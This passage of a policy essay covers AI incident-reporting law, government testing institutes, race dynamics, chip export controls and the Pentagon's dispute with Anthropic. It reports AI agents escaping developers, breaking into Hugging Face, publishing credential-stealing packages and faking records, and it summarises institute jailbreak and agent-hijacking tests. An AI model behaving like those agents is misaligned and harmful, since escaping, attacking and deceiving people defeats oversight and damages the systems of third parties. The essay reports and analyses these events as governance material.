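LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Act's coverage of incidents involving AI models is partly luck, because lawmakers wrote its definition of a serious incident for AI products and never adapted it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and certain violations of fundamental rights. Hacking a company's servers may not count as damage to property. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice do include serious cybersecurity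 breaches, but neither is binding.

The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. Agents running on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which strengthened the case for reporting. An attack by internal models alone might never have been reported to the AI Office.

OpenAI didn't report at least one other incident to the AI Office. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or keys. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

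The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), her officials had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't fix that, so LawAI wants California to also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

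The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. One official says the AI Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. A court may therefore have to decide whether the Act, Europe's main AI law, covers the most serious AI incident so far.

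California's SB 53 was probably weaker here. Under it, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another category requires a much larger disaster. The last covers models that deceive their developers, as OpenAI's agents did when they faked some of their records. But the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer can easily decide that it doesn't. Even after receiving a report, state officials have no power under SB 53 to order a technical investigation.

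LawAI proposes a list of events that developers would have to report even if no one was hurt, including any autonomous cyberattack by a model. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes to SB 53's definition. He had just signed two laws that set independence standards for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that these laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor. If the legislature fixes the definition, part of SB 53's value will be that it gave California a law to amend.

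### What the UK's testers found

The UK built technical expertise in government without passing a law on frontier models. It set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, after ChatGPT had raised doubts about whether existing regulators were enough (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). By 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The institute can't force a company to hand over a model or stop a release, so its influence depends on finding things that developers want to know.

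One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results don't show that either model could take over a well-protected company's network. The tests gave the government its own measurement of a dangerous ability within weeks, much faster than most regulators work.

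The institute also tries to break companies' safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. In 2025 they sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its software and filters in response. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after the testers found a way to hide harmful requests from its filters. Both companies described these fixes publicly in September 2025.

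A more recent case shows the limits of testing by invitation. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards before release, but the copy it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't confirm that the final version worked.

Safeguards have improved. In December 2025 the institute reported that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse had taken ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. It still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Companies had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so the institute deserves credit for only part of the improvement.

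The fixes are good evidence of changed behaviour, because both the company and the tester describe the flaw and the fix. How much harm they prevented depends on whether the company would have found the flaw itself and whether a criminal would have found it first. The institute's budget is small enough to be worthwhile even if it prevented little harm. If an AI-assisted attack would do £10 billion of damage, lowering the yearly chance of one by about two thirds of a percentage point would justify spending £66 million a year.

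### What the American centre found

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. That July, its testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and does tasks for its user. OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and could then take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

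This is the best example of a public tester improving on a company's own assessment, since the company had looked at the same flaws and misjudged them. No law required the work, and the administration at the time had just revoked the duty to share test results.

CAISI also publishes comparisons of AI models. In September 2025 it reported that, when testers used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 per cent. These comparisons can warn customers, but a private report is much more useful to a foreign developer trying to fix a flaw.

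Neither body can easily act against a company that stops cooperating. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that outside testers who depend on developers for access to the next model may soften their conclusions. Even a public institute, which doesn't need developers' fees, needs access to their models. A legal right to test the models would remove that pressure, but companies might then share less of what they now provide voluntarily, such as internal rules and versions of a model without safeguards.

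### What compliance costs

The most detailed cost estimates cover the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, not the duties on frontier developers. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value.

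The Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the same organisation as ITIF, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems, and that many companies already did some of the required work. The added cost depends on what a company already does. A bank that already documents its credit models pays little extra, while a startup with no such system could pay a great deal.

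None of these forecasts has been tested, because the EU postponed the rules. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Waiting was sensible because the technical standards for compliance were late, and companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required. But people who are refused a job or a loan by a faulty system will wait longer for protection, and companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to.

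Some AI products have also reached the EU late, and critics blame EU rules. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in 2023, about two months after most other countries, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new models for images and text from Europe because the rules were too unpredictable. These delays came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. Google's delay involved data protection, as did much of Meta's complaint, and Apple blamed a competition law. The delays were mainly due to general laws, which would still apply without AI-specific rules.

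CCIA's $600 billion estimate for preemption is the largest figure in the American debate. Broadband Breakfast notes that it depends on the group's assumptions about both productivity and adoption. The estimate includes $561 billion of extra tax revenue. Federal taxes take about 17 per cent of national income, so that revenue would require roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output, a little under 1 per cent of what the United States is likely to produce over the decade.

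Whether state laws could do that much damage depends on how much AI would otherwise add. At the low end of the estimates that Furman cites, AI raises productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, which makes output about 0.5 per cent higher on average over ten years. State laws would have to wipe out that whole gain and also harm the rest of the economy. At the high end, AI adds a full percentage point a year and output is about 5.5 per cent higher on average, so the laws would have to block around a sixth of the gain. Broad and conflicting rules in many states could do that, but a law like SB 53, which puts reporting duties on a few of the richest companies in the world, is very unlikely to.

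The figure also describes the federal budget, so it leaves out any harm that state laws prevent and isn't an estimate of those laws' net cost.

### When governments support AI research

Policies that support AI can also disappoint. In *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues studied what happened to AI inventors after their country adopted its first national policy to support AI. They collected 188 policies from just over 40 countries and about 1.6 million AI patent applications filed between 2006 and 2019. They compared inventors in countries with a policy to inventors in countries that had none yet, before and after the policy began.

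Inventors covered by a policy filed more AI patents than before, but 9.1 per cent fewer than they would have if their output had grown as fast as in the comparison countries. Later patents cited each of their patents about 30 per cent less often on average. The shortfall in patents outside AI was smaller and mostly insignificant, so a general economic slowdown is less likely to explain the result.

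Liu and colleagues think that support encouraged inventors to try riskier ideas. After a policy, patents were more likely to receive no citations, but also more likely to be among the most cited 1 per cent. The policies could therefore be working as intended, with benefits arriving later. But the study also found that governments often failed to pick the best projects, which would make the decline a real loss.

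The result has limits. Governments don't adopt AI policies at random, and countries where the number of AI inventors was already falling were more likely to adopt one. Patents miss the large share of AI progress that appears in papers, shared software and trade secrets. The American policy in the study is a robotics programme from 2011, and the patent data end in 2019, before today's chatbots and before any law on frontier developers. The researchers found a decline after policies that set standards and rules as well as after grants, but those policies had little in common with SB 53. The study is a reason to doubt that public money automatically speeds up AI, but it doesn't estimate what safety rules cost.

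### What would measure the effect

A good reporting law raises the number of incidents officials know about, so comparing counts before and after the law doesn't show whether it works. If real incidents fell from 20 a year to 15 after a law took effect, while the share that officials heard about rose from 30 to 80 per cent, the official count would double from 6 to 12 and the law would appear to have failed. Regulators would need an independent estimate of how many incidents companies miss or don't report, which they could get by inspecting a random sample of a developer's logs.

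They would also need to know how much companies use their agents. If incidents stay level while agents do ten times as much work, each hour of work has become much safer. No law described here requires developers to publish total hours of agent activity or a similar measure, although they could easily calculate one.

Serious incidents are rare, which makes real improvements hard to detect. If the true rate stays at 10 a year, chance alone will produce 7 or fewer in more than a fifth of years. Near misses are more common, so counting them would reveal a trend sooner. LawAI wants California to require reports of near misses because they serve as warnings, and the reports would be just as useful for judging the law.

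Comparison groups are also hard to find. A developer usually has one safety policy for the whole world, so SB 53 may change what the developer does in Texas and London as much as in California. Consumer rules are easier to study because companies can apply them in one place. In September 2026 California passed a law on companion chatbots, described in National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. By default, children's accounts must stop after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. Researchers could compare children's use, sleep and self-harm in California with other states, unless companies introduce the same limits everywhere.

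Public test results don't show which flaws the developer already knew about. Before each test, the developer could give the institute a sealed list of the flaws it had found and planned to fix. The institute could open the list afterwards to see which of its discoveries were new. Testers could then retest the repaired model and record how much longer it took to break.

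## What happens when governments treat AI as a contest between states?

When a public tester finds that a new model can take over a company's computer network, officials may decide that such models need stronger safeguards. They may also decide that their country must have a better model before a rival does. Many people who think government attention makes AI more dangerous fear this second reaction, which fits what Karnofsky called the competition frame.

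### From a belief about power to weaker safeguards

Governments have the strongest reason to race if they believe that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) could dominate all the others. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". To someone who believes this, a three-month safety test looks like three months in which a rival might win.

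The belief can change policy step by step:

1. The government pays to speed up AI at home. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people.
2. It removes or blocks rules that might slow its own companies down. A January 2025 order by President Trump pledged to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".
3. It makes the work more secret, because a rival that steals a model has caught up for almost nothing. Outside researchers and voters then find it harder to check what the developers are doing.
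4. The rival government sees all this and does the same, which seems to prove that the first government was right to worry.

A contest between states can produce dangerous AI even if nobody involved wants it. Companies can also encourage the contest for their own reasons. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" while lobbying on federal AI policy.

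### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself. They say the case needs two premises, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They accept both premises for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

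Treating AI as a contest between states could cause a war before anyone wins. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include a way to defeat its nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would see an American project to gain one as a threat to its existence. Either might try to stop the project with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could hardly hide a project that uses so much electricity and so many chips. Spies could erase the American lead by stealing the results, and preventing such theft would give rivals more reason to attack. A rival might hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

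Losing control of the AI also becomes more likely. Other countries could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. Researchers would then have little time to check whether methods for controlling one system still work on a much stronger one.

Even a country that won the contest and kept control of its AI might lose its democracy. A company, project leader or security agency with a decisive advantage over foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over the country's own citizens, which would make a coup much easier. The project would also have gained that advantage quickly and in secret, without public debate.

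Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example of why a government might still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which the United States considers equally bad. Building looks better. But building would be worse if the race also brought more than about an 11 per cent chance of an equally bad war, or if an agreement could bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

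They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. In their illustration, a state gets these payoffs, where higher is better:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their table matches their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the state's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine.

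This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a government valued racing alone at 9, it would need more than a 50% chance that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever the rival does. A leader who is confident of controlling superintelligence and likes the idea of dominating other countries could easily value it that highly. The argument therefore works best on governments that already take the dangers seriously.

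It also depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That now seems doubtful, since the companies training the most capable models sell them to both ordinary customers and armed forces. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, but would find it harder to tell what a particular training run was for.

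Later papers have built on this argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Does dropping rules help a country win?

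Few politicians call for a secret superintelligence project. A much more common view is that a country should win first and deal with the risks later, because rules slow it down. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says this makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules cause enough delay to matter, and being first improves security more than weak oversight harms it.

His best evidence is against the idea that a lead in AI will last. On one measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. It narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread through published models, theft and researchers changing jobs. These figures show that a lead can shrink quickly,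 but they stop in early 2025, and a gap on public tests can widen again when a new generation of models appears.

The evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. Abiri reports that 67 per cent of companies in a pilot of a US government risk framework said it had streamlined their internal reviews. But the framework is voluntary, so companies that found it a burden could avoid it. He also points out that China's rules delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This shows that Chinese developers do face regulation, but also that a safety review can set a company back half a year.

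Abiri considers the third assumption over different periods. Weak oversight makes it easier for hostile states to spread disinformation and attack computer systems now, and may help small groups make biological weapons later. In the long run, a government that dropped its rules to win might deploy an AI that it couldn't control. The Hugging Face break-in gives this worry some support, because being ahead of China protected neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face.

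### What a lead could buy

The best argument for competing is that someone will probably build superintelligence, so it matters who does and how much time they have. A developer that is a year ahead, unlike one that is a week ahead, could spend several months on safety and still finish first. In 2024, before his appeals to slow down, Dario Amodei made the related argument that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" over authoritarian states. Someone who thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence would last forever has good reason to accept some risk to prevent one.

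Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model partly supports this. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. Suppose a government policy raises its side's lead to 0.5. If enmity stays the same, the leader can be completely safe. But if the policy also raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent, despite the bigger lead.

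A lead therefore helps if the government can get it without making the rivalry much worse, and if the leader uses it to improve safety. Abiri's evidence suggests that the leader may also have to use it quickly. Officials who have justified every step by the danger of losing may find it hard to announce, near the end of the contest, that the country is far enough ahead to slow down.

The argument about authoritarian states is harder to dismiss. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they object that the United States might not stay democratic after winning. The strength of this objection depends partly on how the US government already uses its power over AI companies.

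### Chip export controls as a test

Chip export limits are the clearest case of a government restricting AI to stay ahead of a rival. The United States uses them to keep China from getting enough advanced chips to match American AI, especially for the Chinese military. If the limits work, they widen the American lead without weakening safety rules at home, so they should be one of the safer ways to compete.

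Export controls have made chips harder for Chinese developers to get, but the developers have adapted. According to Abiri, Chinese companies raised their imports from $2.9 billion to $5 billion before controls took effect. DeepSeek trained its successful model of January 2025 on H800 chips, which were less powerful than Nvidia's best and later came under the controls too. Abiri takes this as evidence that better methods can make up for worse hardware. But DeepSeek might have done even better with more chips, so its success doesn't show that the controls failed. Abiri also cites a study of thirty chip companies that found no sign of harm to innovation, but chip companies can keep inventing even while Chinese AI developers are short of chips.

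Smuggling is another way around the controls. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. The case shows that enforcement was slow, but not how many chips reached China.

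The government also loosened the controls itself. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

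None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China, so the approvals aren't evidence that the reversal had strengthened Chinese AI. But the policy had become inconsistent, because one department was licensing chips for companies that another considered part of China's military effort. A company that stood to earn a great deal had helped bring this about.

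Congress is now pushing for tighter restrictions instead. A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support putting chip restrictions into the annual defence bill. Nvidia has also begun requiring some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Such checks could be useful beyond the contest between states, since an international limit on large training runs would need them too.

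The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat, though nobody can observe how fast it would have advanced without them. They are much less likely to have slowed AI overall, because American companies lead AI development and can buy chips that would otherwise have gone to China. They have clearly shifted some computing to data centres in Southeast Asia and some research towards doing more with fewer chips.

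The effect of chip export controls on the rivalry is harder to judge. A country that can't buy chips has more reason to make its own and to expect hostility. Yet the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI in the same month that the US tightened its rules on renting chips. The worst policy would make China more hostile but still let it have the chips, and the export licences came close to doing that.

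### The Pentagon against Anthropic

A government in a race may also become less willing to accept safeguards its own companies have chosen. The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models for military purposes in 2024. During contract talks in the winter of 2025–26, it demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

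Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline. TechRadar reported that he threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and to make it comply by using the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to fill government orders. Amodei refused despite the threats, which are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

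Trump and Hegseth carried out the first threat on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They told all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials normally use the label for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The armed forces still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

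The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, but wouldn't let a supplier set limits on its use. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Officials also feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. They had some evidence for this fear. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The government also has a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service.

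**Anthropic's reasons.** Anthropic said today's AI isn't reliable enough to replace trained troops' judgement in fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the department to make it more reliable. It also said that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions applied only to broad types of use.

The Pentagon and Anthropic still describe the limits differently. In a November television interview reposted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions would cover far more than the two exceptions.

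Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and it got opposite results:

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply chain law of 2018 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
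| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already temporarily blocked the first designation in March. In August she called the government's evidence "slim" and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of the company.

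The appeals court in Washington disagreed about the motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements. The majority also ruled that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, and it excused the department for skipping steps the law requires before an exclusion. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

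The case may not be over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

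A government is entitled to choose another supplier if it doesn't like a company's terms. If the Pentagon had let the contract end, the episode would be little evidence of whether state power over AI is dangerous. The ban on unrelated business went much further, and the government imposed it using a power Congress intended for hostile suppliers. The California injunction stopped that ban, which shows that courts can limit such abuses, though the company had to fight for months.

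The surviving designation could still change how developers behave. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use the law against any American supplier whose limits conflict with its operational needs. A company that hopes for military contracts has a reason to drop such limits before anyone asks. Exclusion might put a small developer that depends on the government out of business, but it may matter less to a very large company. Anthropic went public in November, valued at almost $2 trillion, while still excluded from Pentagon contracts.

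Congress could decide whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so that neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive would have to set the limits in a contract.

### One government project or several private ones?

Some people worried about AI think a government should take over its development before AI gets more dangerous, or at least merge the leading projects into one. The government could start by asking companies for regular, unofficial progress reports, without nationalising any of them. Laws on exporting military technology would give companies good reason to cooperate. The government could take firmer control later if AI began to look decisive for national security.

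The main benefit of merging AI developers into a single project would be fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five competing developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent. If they merged into one project no more dangerous than each was alone, the chance would fall to 5 per cent. A single project could also wait without losing customers, and the state could protect its models from foreign spies better than most companies can.

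A rival state's reaction could remove this benefit. If the merger led another country to start a rushed project with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the combined risk would be 24 per cent, slightly worse than before. A race between governments could also be more hostile than one between companies, because governments have armies and a history of fighting each other. Secrecy would also be incomplete, as it was in the original Manhattan Project, when spies passed information to the Soviet Union.

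A single project also puts enormous power in a few hands. Nick Bostrom, who helped create the race model, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. An AI project could be more dangerous to democracy than a nuclear one, because its product could help run the police, the intelligence services and propaganda. The Anthropic dispute is a reason to take this seriously, because no outside company could have refused if a government project had been the only source of advanced AI in 2026.

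In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI general and capable enough to transform the economy and national security. Even China could invest, though each country's stake might be capped at 20 per cent. The host government could still set safety standards, block a product or halt development, but it would promise not to seize the company or force out foreign shareholders.

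The idea is that a rival with a share of the profits and some votes has less to fear from losing the race. This arrangement would also spread ownership more widely than a national project, which, if American, would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American project, even if every American had an equal stake. That isn't a big difference, and ordinary shareholders rarely decide anything. Three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest companies.

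Bostrom admits that China would probably continue its own projects, because the United States might refuse to sell it the best AI however many shares it held. He hopes that owning shares would make China feel a little less urgency, and perhaps help persuade it not to race if racing became obviously suicidal. He leaves open whether there should be one leading company or several. A single company would face less pressure to cut corners, but it would be a bigger prize for anyone who wanted to take it over.

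The promise not to seize the company is the weakest part of the plan. It would be easier to keep while AI was one industry among many than once AI determined the outcome of wars. Bostrom suggests deterring seizure by writing the promise into treaties and putting some data centres abroad, although every extra site is another place to steal a model from. Anthropic's flotation moved the industry a little closer to his proposal, since ordinary investors can now buy its shares. But the US government had threatened months earlier to force the company to supply the military, so foreign investors would have good reason to doubt a pledge to leave it independent.

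Neither a national project nor open investment is clearly safer in general. A national project that merges competing companies looks better if those companies are all in one country and no other country is close behind. Private development with outside oversight looks better if a rival would respond to a merger with its own rushed project, or if the government's leaders can't be trusted with a monopoly. American and Chinese developers are both near the frontier, so a merger on one side alone is a gamble on how the other would react.

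Washington and Beijing could instead work together to limit who else can build the most dangerous AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to curb the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining enemies. That would reduce the number of projects without giving one state control of them all. But it would require other countries to accept intrusive monitoring by the two that already have the technology.

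### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have at least begun to talk. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

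In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a direct channel to warn each other quickly about serious AI incidents, and that they expected to share good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences. After Trump and Xi met again in China that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

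This counts against the claim that rivalry makes all cooperation impossible, but it is much weaker evidence that the two countries will limit a race. Neither has agreed to slow down, accept inspections or give up any kind of AI, and an unwritten promise about human control is easy to reinterpret. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

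The incident channel may be the most useful part because it needs little trust. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's systems the way they broke into Hugging Face's, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Both governments would benefit from a quick warning that nobody had ordered it, even while competing to build the next model. But Washington can give that warning only if it knows what its companies' agents are doing.

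## Would more government action than now expected help?

The US government will probably do more about AI in 2027 than it did in 2026, even if nobody campaigns harder for it. The marginal question is whether it should do somewhat more than that, or act earlier or more strictly. The answer depends on what is already likely to happen and on what kind of further action people have in mind.

### What is already coming

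The November elections gave Democrats a 56–44 Senate majority and a 257–172 lead in the House with a few races still open, according to Reuters' *Democrats won big in the midterms*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 33 Republican House members. Senator John Boozman, a Republican, said he didn't expect Congress to override any of Trump's vetoes.

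Democrats will also gain powers they can use without passing an AI law. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) lists subpoenas, control over the confirmation of officials, and bargaining power over spending and other bills that Congress must pass. It is therefore reasonable to expect many investigations over the next two years, perhaps a safety law that Trump can accept, and no strict law that he opposes. Other issues will also compete with AI for Congress's time. Reuters expects early votes on the war with Iran, health care and food aid for the poor, and insider trading by members of Congress.

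Public opinion favours caution, but it already did long before the elections. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 survey, conducted for a think tank that favours caution, in which 72 per cent of American voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. In September 2026, 64 per cent of adults told AP and NORC, a research centre, that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Between the two polls, the federal government created a duty to report safety tests and then dropped it, so a large majority for caution can evidently coexist with very little regulation.

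People who want caution on AI don't agree on who should provide it. In a December 2025 poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28 per cent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI. Many people also want two things that may conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI to slow down, but that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China.

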